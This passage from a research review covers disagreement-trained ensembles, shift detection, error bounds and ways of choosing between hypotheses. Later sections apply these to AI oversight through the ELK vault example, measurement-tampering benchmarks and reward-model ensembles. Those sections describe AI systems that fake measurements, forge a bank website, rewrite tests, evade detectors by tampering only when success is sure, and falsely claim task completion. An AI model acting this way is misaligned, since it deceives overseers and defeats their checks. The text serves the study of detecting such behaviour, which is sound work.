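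The Detectron trains a classifier to fit the source labels and disagree with the deployed model on a small unlabeled sample. It then trains further classifiers, up to five in all, to disagree with the model only on cases where no earlier classifier has. To prioritize the source labels, Ginsberg and colleagues weight each disagreement by 1/(*m* + 1), where *m* is the number of cases in the sample. Disagreeing on the entire sample then counts for less than classifying one more source case correctly, at least if each case is scored simply as right or wrong.

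A flexible classifier can learn to disagree on some cases in any sample, so the number of disagreements means little on its own. The Detectron therefore repeats the procedure on 100 samples of the same size from the source distribution. It reports a harmful shift if the new sample has more disagreements than 95% of those samples.

The table shows how often the test detected a real shift in samples of 10, 20 and 50 cases, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs designed to resemble CIFAR-10, and the Camelyon17 and heart-disease samples come from other hospitals or health systems. The base models were much less accurate on all three.

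| Shifted data | Ordinary ensemble | Trained to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 23%, 40%, 74% | 37%, 54%, 83% |
| Camelyon17 | 10%, 11%, 13% | 97%, 100%, 96% |
| Heart disease | 2%, 0%, 32% | 24%, 57%, 82% |

A version that uses the entropy of the ensemble's averaged probabilities did better on the heart data, with 45%, 88% and 100%. Marchant and colleagues later improved the entropy or disagreement signal by replacing the loss that Ginsberg and colleagues use to train for disagreement. With ten patients and five levels of disease severity, their loss raised the AUROC for shift detection from 0.82 to 0.91. The two losses are equivalent for yes-or-no tasks, so the grader's developers would gain nothing from the change.

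These detection rates don't show that the model is wrong on the disputed cases. On Camelyon17, for instance, a classifier might reveal the shift by recognizing the other hospital's images and contradicting the model on them, whether or not the model was right.

Ginsberg and colleagues offer some evidence about individual cases. They trained ten classifiers, one after another, on samples of 50 images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. As they added classifiers and set aside the disputed images, accuracy on the remaining images rose. They conclude that the model would have misclassified the images disputed early. The rise does show that the model was wrong on disputed images more often than average, but accuracy can rise even if the model classified most of those images correctly. If only six of the grader's 25 flags were on its 20 errors, its accuracy on the other 75 questions would still be 81.3%,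 compared with 80% on all 100, though 76% of the flags would be false alarms.

Training length also affects the flags. In another experiment with samples of 100 images, the gap in disagreement between shifted and familiar samples peaked after about 50 training batches. With much longer training, the classifiers disagreed on nearly every image in both. The Detectron can tolerate some excess disagreement because its comparison samples go through the same training. A developer who wants to review individual questions can't correct for the excess this way, because comparing totals doesn't show which disagreements are excess.

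### Bounding the number of errors without finding them

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) presents a method meant to put an upper limit on a model's error rate on unlabeled target data. The method trains a second classifier, called the critic, to agree with the model on source data and disagree with it on target data. The *disagreement discrepancy* Δ is the share of target cases on which the critic and the model disagree minus the share of source cases on which they disagree.

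If the critic happened to be the true labeling rule, its disagreements with the model would be the model's errors. The model's target error would then equal its source error plus Δ exactly. Nobody has the true rule, so Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the trained critic's Δ is at least as large as the true rule's. Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error ≤ source error + Δ + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ).

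The source error and Δ are measured on held-out samples of n_S source cases and n_T target cases, and the last term allows for sampling error. Suppose the grader makes no mistakes on 10,000 held-out easy questions. The critic agrees with it on all of these but disputes its answers to 25 of 100 held-out hard questions. At δ = 0.01, the last term is 15.5 percentage points, so the limit is 40.5%. With 10,000 hard questions and the same rate of disputes, the last term would be 3.4 points and the limit 28.4%.

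The true error rate of 20% is below both limits, but the limits would be the same if the critic disputed only correct verdicts. The assumption concerns only how much the critic disagrees, so a limit can be valid even if the critic's disputes are useless for finding errors.

D-BAT's worst-case bound rests on a similar idea but can be very loose for a flexible network. Rosenfeld and Garg avoid this by restricting the critic to linear rules applied to either the model's internal features or its output scores. They assume that a critic trained to disagree with the model will do so at least as much as the true rule does. They argue that this should usually hold because the true rule isn't chosen to make the model fail. Apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, as they acknowledge, so the case for it is mostly empirical.

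The experiments tested the method on 11 image datasets with several kinds of training. Thresholded confidence, a method included for comparison, estimates accuracy as the share of target cases on which the model's confidence exceeds a cut-off learned from source data. The table shows the average gap between predicted and true error, and how often the prediction was at least as high as the true error. The last column covers networks trained with DANN or a similar method for matching source and target features.

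| Method | Average gap | High enough | High enough, matched features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30.0% | 18.3% |
| Critic on output scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 75.0% |
| Critic on internal features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |
| Critic on output scores, without the last term | 8.3 points | 75.6% | 41.7% |

Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the weaker results on matched features. One can guess that a case comes from the target data if the critic and the model disagree on it, and from the source data if they agree. With equal numbers of source and target cases, this guess is right (1 + Δ)/2 of the time, or 60% if Δ is 0.2. Training that makes source and target cases hard to tell apart therefore also keeps Δ small, even if the model still makes many errors.

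The assumption can fail even without deliberate matching. Suppose the grader gives persuasive hard answers the same confident scores as persuasive easy ones. A critic given only those scores can't agree on the easy answers while disagreeing on the hard ones. With 10,000 questions of each kind, the limit could then be as low as 3.4% when the true error rate is 20%.

Marchant and colleagues reran these experiments and found that the true error exceeded the limit more often than δ allows when δ was small. Their own loss reduced these violations but did not eliminate them. Their experiments included networks with matched features, which may explain some of the difference from Rosenfeld and Garg's main results.

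### Where agreement stops tracking accuracy

Measuring how often ordinarily trained models agree on the target data takes less compute. On many datasets, models that agree more with others are also more accurate. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with nine others, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. It scored each method by the rank correlation between its predictions and the models' true accuracies. A score of 1 means the method ranked the models correctly, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to accuracy.

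Agreement scored above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. Its average score was 0.67, almost the same as the 0.68 for thresholded confidence. But the results depended heavily on the kind of shift:

| Dataset | Agreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruption | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| ObjectNet | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.47 | 0.22 |
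| CelebA, worst group | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | −0.53 | 0.05 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.64 | 0.30 |

On the last two datasets, models that agreed more tended to be less accurate. Yu and colleagues suspect that shortcuts cause the failures on the worst groups. In CelebA, for example, most blond people in the training data are women, and ordinary models confidently classify blond men as not blond. If several models share this shortcut, they agree on the wrong answer. When Yu and colleagues instead split a dataset by category, where no strong shortcut was present, agreement predicted accuracy well in nearly every category.

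These are the conditions in which training for disagreement should help most, but ODP-Bench can't show whether it does. The benchmark leaves out methods that require training additional models, such as critics and diversified ensembles. It also ranks whole models, so even a score of 0.99 doesn't show that two models disagree on the particular images one of them gets wrong.

### Errors or merely difficulty?

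None of the studies described here compares flags with the difficulty of individual items. The nearest result comes from an ODP-Bench test on images with five levels of artificial corruption. One of the other nine methods, which checks whether a model's answer stays the same after small changes to an image, ranked models less accurately as the corruption became more severe. That test concerns whole datasets, and the method doesn't use disagreement between models.

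The omission matters because models tend to make more mistakes on harder items. If the grader's ensemble just flagged the 25 hardest questions, it could catch many errors without revealing anything about the rules that the easy labels leave open. A crude measure such as question length might then do just as well. Researchers could test this by comparing error rates between disputed and agreed questions of similar difficulty. They would need correct answers for both groups and an independent measure of difficulty, such as the time experts take to answer.

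## How are disputed cases settled, and with how many labels?

Suppose the grader's developers have trained two heads, one that follows correctness and one that follows reader acceptance, but don't know which is which. Choosing between them is called *disambiguation*, and it requires information that the labels on easy cases don't contain. On each of the 20 disputed questions, exactly one head is right, so an accurate label there favors one head over the other. A label on any of the other 80 questions doesn't help, because both heads give the same verdict.

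### Labeling the cases that split a committee

The idea of labeling disputed cases long predates DivDis. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) train a committee of several models on the same labels. They look for an input that half of the committee classifies as positive and half as negative, obtain its label, and retrain the committee with that label included. The members are drawn at random from the version space, the set of rules that fit the labels so far, so an even split suggests that the new label will eliminate about half of those rules. Halving the set provides one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no label can provide.

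One example is a guessing game in which the intended rule is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the learner asks about random numbers, most of them soon fall outside the interval where the threshold could still be, so their labels add nothing. After *P* random labels, the average error is 2/(3(*P* + 2)), which is 5.6% for ten labels. If the learner always asks about the midpoint of the remaining interval, the average error is 1/(3 × 2^*P*), or about 0.03% after ten labels.

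In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) later proved that a committee of two is enough for the error to shrink exponentially with the number of labels, as long as the average information from each label stays above some positive level. They showed that this holds for perceptrons, a type of simple linear classifier.

The advantage over random labeling can be slow to appear. In the perceptron simulations by Seung and colleagues, a committee of two did about as well as random labeling until there was roughly one label per weight. Their analysis assumes that some rule in the class makes no errors. Disputed inputs also become rarer as the members improve. If two members disagree on 1% of inputs, it takes about 100 inputs to find one worth labeling.

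For networks that learn shortcuts, the bigger problem is that the committee may rarely disagree. Networks trained from different seeds are not random draws from the version space, and they can all learn the same shortcut, as the 100 networks in Scimeca and colleagues' study did with color. Diversification is meant to create that disagreement. DivDis also doesn't retrain after each label. It uses the labels only to choose among a few finished heads, which is a much smaller task than finding one rule in a whole version space.

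### Ways to choose between heads

Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose. The first, *active querying*, gives each target case a score for how much the heads disagree on it:

Σ_{i≠j} |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|.

Someone labels the *m* cases with the highest scores, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most of them right. A case that splits 20 confident heads ten against ten has 100 disagreeing pairs, while a 19-to-one split has only 19, so even splits score higher, as they do in query by committee. But DivDis picks all *m* cases at once, so several of them may split the heads in the same way.

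In *random querying*, someone labels a random sample of the target data. They can do this before training starts, because the sample doesn't depend on the heads. But many of the labels go to undisputed cases. If the grader's developers labeled ten of the 100 hard questions at random, they would have about a 10% chance of missing all 20 disputed ones.

The third way uses no target labels. A person looks at which parts of the source images each head relies on, with a tool such as Grad-CAM, and picks the head that relies on the right part. On MNIST-CIFAR, a single source image was enough to tell the digit head from the vehicle head. If a dataset includes object outlines, a program could do this instead. Either way, someone must already know that the vehicle is the intended feature.

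Aligned AI, the startup behind ACE, proposed showing a person the target images on which two hypotheses differ most. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreate a probably apocryphal story about a military tank detector that had learned to recognize the weather. They trained an image classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests photographed on dark days. It separated the training images perfectly but failed on new images where brightness predicted tanks less reliably. Their algorithm then produced a second hypothesis, and they picked out one image that only the first hypothesis classified as a tank and one that only the second did. They report that these two images were enough to see which hypothesis was right.

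A person who looks at such images may also work out that the rejected hypothesis was using brightness, which a count of right and wrong answers would not reveal. However, the post gives no accuracy figures and doesn't explain how the algorithm works. The example also favors the method, because anyone can see whether a photograph contains a tank, whereas few people could tell that a persuasive proof is wrong.

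### How many labels it takes

Lee and colleagues needed one actively chosen label to find the better of DivDis's two heads on MNIST-CIFAR, but about 32 when they chose cases at random. On the completely correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, they used 4 to 128 labels to compare DivDis with two methods that train on the labeled target cases. One adds shortcut-breaking cases to the source data and trains as usual. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, retrains the last layer of a normally trained network on a small set with equal numbers from each group. DivDis with 4 labels had better worst-group accuracy than either method with 128. Even with random querying, it needed substantially fewer labels than the other methods.

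DivDis has this advantage because it uses labels only to choose between two functions it has already learned, while the other methods use labels to teach the network a new one. The comparison doesn't count the unlabeled target images, which DivDis used and the other two methods did not. But the other methods needed someone to identify which cases break the shortcut.

An appendix to the DivDis paper gives a number of random labels that is always enough. With *N* heads, the best head wins with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of labels is

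m = 2 (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ².

Here Δ is the difference in target error between the best head and the second best. The number of labels grows only logarithmically with the number of heads, but it quadruples when Δ is halved. For the grader, Δ is 0.2, since one head is right on every hard question and the other on 80%. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives 220 labels for two heads, which is more than the number of hard questions, and 335 for 20 heads with the same Δ.

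These figures are far too pessimistic for the grader. The proof estimates each head's error separately and doesn't use the fact that the heads agree on most questions. The bound also assumes independent random labels, so it doesn't cover active querying. If one head follows correctness perfectly, a single correct label on a disputed question identifies it. Thirteen random labels have about a 96% chance of including at least one disputed question, and active querying needs only one label.

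Real heads make mistakes on disputed cases too. Suppose the intended head is right on 95% of them and the labels are correct and independent. One label then picks the intended head with probability 0.95. A majority of three labels picks it with probability

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 0.993.

If 5% of the labels are also wrong, independently of the head's mistakes, these probabilities fall to 0.905 and about 0.975. Independence is a strong assumption for active querying, because the most disputed cases may resemble one another. If three of the grader's questions depend on the same trick, labeling all three may add little information beyond labeling one.

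A few extra labels can also show that no head follows the intended rule. A head that is right on 95% of disputed cases will match at least 13 of 16 independent labels about 99% of the time. If the winning head matches only nine, either it doesn't follow the intended rule or the labels are bad, and developers shouldn't rely on it just because it matched more labels than the other.

### Creating cases that separate the candidates

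If the existing cases don't separate the candidates, someone can make new ones. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, published in September 2026, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) do this to find out what a trained network responds to. Their candidates are causal models, which describe how the parts of an image determine the network's output. All of them fit the outputs already observed but may predict different outputs for edited images. The method works as follows:

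1. Find the cheapest edit for which two remaining candidates predict different outputs.
2. Make the edit and run the network on the result.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted the wrong output.
4. Repeat until no edit within a chosen cost limit separates the remaining candidates.

If the true description was among the candidates, all the survivors now correctly predict the network's output for every permitted edit within that limit. When outputs are continuous, as in the main experiment, a prediction counts as correct if it is within a small tolerance of the network's output. Checking whether the method can stop doesn't require knowing the true description.

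In that experiment, each image shows three digits. The first digit selects one of the other two, and the label is whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the source images, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish, so color predicts size perfectly. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. But on images with one digit edited, their answers differed from the correct, shape-based labels 26% of the time.

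The researchers then audited 18 other networks. The magnitude of an edit was the change in hue for recoloring a digit, and 1 for swapping a digit for one of the other size. With a limit of 0.5 per edit, the method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image, with a total magnitude of 4.0. The total was 5.3 when choosing at random among edits on which candidates disagreed, and 33.9 when choosing at random among all edits. Most of the reduction therefore came from testing only disputed edits, rather than from testing the smallest first. The true description was among the candidates for 96% of the images, and the final guarantee was correct in all 1,728 runs on those images.

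This procedure needs no human labels because the network supplies every answer. For the same reason, it can show which rule a head follows but not whether that rule gives correct verdicts. It also requires a list of possible edits and a set of candidate descriptions. In these networks each digit had its own internal unit, but a language model's representation of correctness is unlikely to be so neatly separated.

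### Averaging instead of choosing

A developer without labels can also keep all the hypotheses and average them. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues do this in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (July 2026). *Test-time adaptation* adjusts a finished model on unlabeled target data, usually by making its predictions more confident. They first ran one such method, DeYO, with five random seeds on blurred photographs. The final models were almost equally confident, but their accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, so confidence could not have identified the best one.

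The paper's own method adapts several copies of the model's normalization layers, rewards the copies for differing, and averages their predictions. On 15 kinds of image corruption, with a vision transformer that adapted to one image at a time, DeYO averaged 60.6%, a plain ensemble of adapted copies 62.2%, and the three diversified versions between 62.9% and 63.4%. More than half of the improvement came from averaging alone. The gain was much larger on the blurred photographs where DeYO was unstable, with averages of 38.4% for DeYO, 47.2% for the plain ensemble and 54.8% for the best diversified version.

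Averaging helps when the copies make different mistakes, as they may on corrupted images, but it doesn't settle a conflict between two consistent rules. If the grader's heads are equally confident in opposite answers, their average on each of the 20 disputed questions is 50–50.

### When nobody can label the disputed cases reliably

People's labels may be least reliable on disputed cases. The grader's heads disagree where a typical reader would be wrong, so if the labelers are typical readers, every label will match the wrong head. More labels would then only make the developers more confident in the wrong choice.

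One option is to have experts label cases slowly and carefully. If an expert needs a day to verify one answer, checking all 100 questions takes 100 days, checking the 20 disputed ones takes 20, and labeling three to choose between the heads takes three. The best argument for disambiguation in hard domains is that experts may have time to label enough cases to choose a head, even when they don't have time to label enough for training.

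The experts must be right more often than not, though. If one head is always correct and each expert label is independently correct 60% of the time, a majority vote of three labels picks the right head only 65% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65 labels. If persuasive errors fool the experts so often that only 40% of their labels are correct, a majority vote of three picks the right head 35% of the time, and a majority vote of 19 only 19%.

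The developers can improve the labels by choosing disputed questions whose answers are easy to verify, such as calculations that a computer can check. They don't have to start with the most disputed questions, because any question on which two heads disagree helps distinguish between them. The risk is that a head may behave differently on questions that are harder to check. For example, it may judge short calculations correctly but call correct long proofs wrong and flawed ones right.

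Inspecting the heads' reasons avoids the need for labels on hard cases, but it takes people's time and suitable tools. Highlighting the parts of the input each head relies on works on MNIST-CIFAR because the digit and the vehicle occupy different halves of the image. For the grader, though, highlighting might mark the same sentence for both heads, for one because it is true and for the other because it is convincing. Editing the input could be more informative. For example, someone could make a correct answer to an easy question sound hesitant while keeping it correct, then see which head changes its verdict. This tests only the differences that someone thinks of, and a head that passes on easy answers could still use another rule on hard ones.

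Explanations can also all be wrong in the same way. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks in which the output bypassed an internal unit that every candidate explanation relied on. When the researchers allowed edits to that unit, the candidates all predicted the same effects, but those effects did not occur. The method tests only disputed edits, so it did not check these predictions. With a cost limit of 1, it ended with a false guarantee in 97% of runs.

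The third option is to act only on answers that all the hypotheses share. The grader would then leave 20 of the 100 questions unanswered, and could leave nearly all of them unanswered if the heads disagree for artificial reasons. This option fails when the hypotheses share a mistake, as the candidates did in the bypass experiment. Only checks on agreed cases can reveal such mistakes, and 20 random checks exposed 69% of the false guarantees in that experiment.

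If a share ρ of agreed answers is wrong, the developers need about ln(1/β)/ρ random checks to find at least one error with probability 1 − β. With an error rate of 5%, they need about 60 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. If four of the grader's 80 agreed verdicts were wrong, they would have to check 42 of the 80 for the same chance. Choosing between two good heads takes only a few labels, so experts would spend most of their time on questions where the heads agree. If experts can't judge those questions, abstaining on disputed ones limits how often the developers rely on the grader, but they can't measure how often it is wrong when they do.

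## What happens on tasks that resemble the oversight of AI systems?

AI developers face the grader's problem on a larger scale, because labels on cases that people understand fit both "report what is true" and "report what people would believe". *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with the example of a diamond in a vault.

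An AI system guards the vault. Its prediction model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system searches for sequences that lead to videos people would approve of. Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video would look fine even though the diamond was gone.

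To predict that video correctly, the prediction model must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second head, called the reporter, which shares the model's earlier layers and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on scenarios simple enough for them to be sure of the answers. At least two reporters would fit these labels:

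- The *direct translator* reads the answer off the prediction model's own representation of the vault.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

Both reporters answer every easy question correctly, so they have the same training loss. Their answers differ only when tampering would fool a person. The direct translator corresponds to a grader that judges correctness, and the human simulator corresponds to one that judges reader acceptance. Mistakes in the easy labels would favor the human simulator, just as they would favor the grader that judges reader acceptance.

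Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can describe one plausible world in which it finds the wrong reporter. Training several reporters is a less ambitious response, since only one of them has to be the direct translator, as long as someone can later tell which one. The vault example gives some reason to hope that the intended rule is easy to learn, because the prediction model has already computed most of what is needed to locate the diamond. But the human simulator can use the same model, and nobody knows which reporter training would find more easily.

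### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong's work on *concept extrapolation* appears to be the earliest research program in AI alignment built on generating several interpretations of the same labels. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls the underlying problem "model splintering", in which the concepts that define a goal break down. *Reward splintering for AI design* explains that labels such as "happiness" and "human being" usually stand for a collection of correlated features. When those features stop occurring together, the label no longer determines what to do. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI systems need to be able to extend a concept safely from the context that defined it to more general contexts.

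Aligned AI, the startup behind ACE, turned this idea into an image benchmark called HappyFaces in 2022. In *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, each picture shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labeled pictures, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" on them and the others have "SAD". The unlabeled pictures include all four combinations. The task is to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word. A person can then label a single picture where the two conflict to show which classifier was meant.

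Two classifiers that both relied on the word would average 75%, because they would always be right about the word and right half the time about the expression. Aligned AI's method, unpublished at the time, reached 92.5% when the word and face conflicted in only 10% of the unlabeled pictures, and it averaged 90.3% over rates from 0 to 30%. A commenter on the post suggested the simpler approach of sorting the unlabeled pictures into four clusters and using the labeled pictures to identify two of them. This might work for HappyFaces, but the grader's hard questions are unlikely to fall into four clear groups.

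### An agent that can pursue either goal

Aligned AI next applied the idea to an agent that plays *CoinRun*, a video game in which "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward during training (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023). The ordinary agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. In new levels where the coin was not at the right-hand end, it sometimes ran past the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

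The ACE agent went through several further steps:

1. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, recording the first 50 time steps of each and receiving no reward.
2. ACE compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to going right and the other to getting the coin.
3. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the coin.
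4. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on the new levels, with the chosen function supplying the reward.

The researchers also tried a "prudent" agent that skipped the human choice and maximized the average of the two candidate rewards. They tested every agent on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mix of moving and jumping right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
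| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, reward chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The prudent agent shows that developers don't always have to choose between hypotheses. A player can often satisfy both by getting the coin and still reaching the right-hand end. A grader can't satisfy both hypotheses on a disputed question, because an answer can't be both right and wrong.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the problem of goals generalizing wrongly is solvable, but results from one game are weak support for that claim. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper gives one success rate per agent and doesn't report how much it would vary between training runs. It also doesn't compare ACE with DivDis or any other way of generating reward functions. Nor does it include an ordinary agent trained for 100,000 extra time steps on the new levels, although that is very little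 training compared with 200 million steps.

The larger limitation is that the method was proprietary. The paper describes ACE's inputs and outputs but not the loss or training procedure that separated the two rewards, so other researchers could not use it to reproduce the result. Daniels and colleagues published a loss for ACE in 2025, but they applied it to yes-or-no classifiers of images and text, and it isn't clear how closely that loss matches the version used in the game.

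### A benchmark with faked measurements

The closest test of diversification on an oversight problem uses data from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). *Measurement tampering* means manipulating the measurements people use to judge an outcome, so that the outcome looks good when it isn't. For example, a coding model might alter unit tests to make them pass.

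Each case in the benchmark has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a hidden fact about whether the desired outcome occurred. In the *trusted* cases, which serve as source data, every measurement is correct. The *untrusted* cases are more varied and harder to understand, and some contain tampering. When all the measurements are positive, a case is a *real positive* if the outcome is good and a *fake positive* if it is bad. The intended rule is "the outcome is good" and the shortcut is "all the measurements are positive", and the two are completely correlated in the trusted data.

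Roger and colleagues score each method by its AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones. A method that perfectly follows the shortcut scores 0.5, because it gives both the same answer.

One of their four datasets is a code version of the vault. Each text is a short Python program that places a diamond in a vault, then lets a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. Three printed outputs then measure the shine and hardness of the vault's contents and check whether the word "Diamond" appears. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond, a rock left in the vault passes the hardness check, and the protector's code has rewritten the functions behind the other two outputs. Trusted programs use only 29 action templates, none of which leads to successful tampering, while untrusted programs also use 76 others.

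For another dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that must make a certain profit by a deadline. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, calling the bank and analyzing the transactions. In one fake positive, the system plans to forge the bank's website and send the auditor a deceptive email. In other untrusted stories, the system really makes the money, but by hacking or forgery, so signs of dishonesty alone don't identify tampering. GPT-4 also supplies the hidden fact, so the stories are an imperfect stand-in for real audits.

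### Looking for failed attempts

The most successful method in the benchmark looks for traces of tampering that only partly worked. In the diamond data, 15% of the untrusted programs have a mixture of positive and negative measurements. A robber might have replaced the diamond with something equally shiny but softer, for example. Roger and colleagues exploit such cases as follows:

1. Train a language model to predict all the measurements, on both trusted and untrusted cases.
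2. Freeze the model and collect the untrusted cases whose measurements conflict.
3. Train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal signals, to distinguish these cases from the trusted ones.
4. Use the probe to score untrusted cases whose measurements are all positive.

Roger and colleagues' "probing for evidence of tamper" is based on the hope that successful tampering leaves internal signals similar to those of failed tampering. It doesn't need labels for real or fake positives, but it needs some failed attempts. An AI system that tampered only when it was sure to succeed would not provide them.

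### How ACE and DivDis performed

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on the diamonds, using the code model CodeGen-350M, and on the stories, using the language model Pythia-1B. They averaged the results over eight random seeds. Both methods treated the untrusted cases as unlabeled and ignored their measurements.

The AI system in these datasets has no reason to fake a measurement when the outcome is good, so ACE rewarded only disagreements in which the measurement head output "yes" and the outcome head output "no". This also determined in advance which head was which, so nobody had to label disputed cases to choose between them. The grader's developers would not have this advantage, because readers both reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones.

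ACE's bound on disagreement was 0.1, close to the true mix rate, since about 10% of the untrusted cases were fake positives. DivDis was less well suited to the task. In the original diamond data, half of the untrusted programs have all-positive measurements and about 40% have a good outcome, so the DivDis penalty is proper at a mix rate of 0.5 rather than the true rate of about 0.1.

| Method | Diamonds | Stories |
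|---|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | Within 1% of probing | Below probing, far above the baselines |
| DivDis | Above the baselines, below ACE | Above the baselines, well below ACE |

Both diversified methods did better than the two baselines, which were a classifier trained only on the trusted cases and the original model's prediction that all the measurements would be positive. Training for disagreement therefore recovered information about the outcome that ordinary training missed.

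The result is also evidence against a simple form of artificial disagreement, in which the outcome head answers "no" just because a program looks unfamiliar. Such a head would have rejected real and fake positives alike, giving an AUROC of about 0.5, and ACE scored far higher on the diamonds. However, a head with a high AUROC could still reject many real positives, so someone would need to choose a suitable threshold before using it to flag cases.

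The scores are not very stable across studies. Roger and colleagues reported 0.95 and 0.86 for probing, using a slightly larger Pythia model on the stories. The jump to 0.961 on the stories is as large as some differences between methods. Daniels and colleagues suspect random initialization and the order of the training data explain the change, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

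Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could be useful when an AI system never leaves traces of failed tampering, because ACE's loss doesn't use conflicting measurements. They did not test this by removing the cases with conflicting measurements. The setup seems to start every method from a model already trained to predict measurements on untrusted cases. If ACE started from that model, the untrusted measurements, including those from failed tampering, had already shaped the features its heads relied on. A stricter test would also leave the cases with conflicting measurements out of this initial training.

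### The dataset closest to the grader

Roger and colleagues' diamond and story datasets resemble the vault, but their dataset of programming problems is closer to the grader. Each case shows a problem, five to ten tests and a proposed function, and the hidden fact is whether the function is correct. Trusted functions have at most four lines, and the researchers removed incorrect ones that passed some of the tests. A fake positive is a longer function that passes every test shown but is wrong. "Passes the tests" plays the same role here as "a typical reader would accept it".

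None of the specialized methods, including probing for evidence of tampering, beat the simple baselines on this dataset. The task was hard for the models of the time. CodeGen-2B predicted individual test results with an AUROC of only 0.77, and Roger and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to poor prediction. A model that can't determine what a function does has no representation of correctness for a head to use. This dataset also lacks strong traces of failed tampering, which removes probing's main advantage.

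Daniels and colleagues did not include the coding task in their test. It would have been the best of the four for finding out whether diversification helps when good and bad answers differ only in correctness, though a failure would have been hard to interpret with such weak models. Current models are much better at code, so running the test on this task with one of them would be informative.

Roger and colleagues also used fixed datasets, in which nothing adapted to avoid detection. An AI system trained against a detector could learn forms of tampering that the detector misses. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites more realistic cases from developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed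 the task in 29% of samples.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers already use ensembles for a related purpose. A *reward model* learns from human comparisons to score a language model's answers, and developers then train the language model to get high scores. With enough training, the language model starts producing answers that score well without being good, which researchers call overoptimization.

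*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) trained several reward models from different random seeds and combined their scores cautiously, either by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty when the scores varied. Both methods nearly eliminated overoptimization when the language model generated many answers and kept the one with the highest combined score.

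Taking the lowest score is similar to the prudent strategy in CoinRun. Suppose developers train a language model against two graders, one that follows correctness and one that follows reader acceptance. If an answer earns a reward only when both graders score it highly, persuasive falsehoods earn nothing, and the developers don't need to know which grader is which. However, correct answers also earn nothing if they don't convince a typical reader. If the answers to half of the grader's 100 hard questions are correct, ten of those 50 would go unrewarded.

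This protection disappears if both graders score answers by whether readers accept them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found a version of this problem. Reward models that did equally well on familiar data gave quite different scores once a language model had been trained against one of them. Ensembles reduced this overoptimization, and they worked better when the members differed in pretraining seeds as well as fine-tuning seeds. But some errors remained because all the members shared them. For example, reward models for helpfulness tended to favor answers formatted as lists, so combining their scores did not stop the language model from producing more lists.

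Neither team trained its reward models to disagree. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It trains a language model to search for answers that one reward model scores highly and another does not, which generates new disputed cases instead of relying on those in an existing dataset. The researchers then add these answers to the training data as examples of bad ones. This assumes that the high score is wrong whenever the other model disagrees, so a correct answer that only one model scores highly would be labeled as bad. The search also can't expose an error that both models make.

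### Training on easy questions

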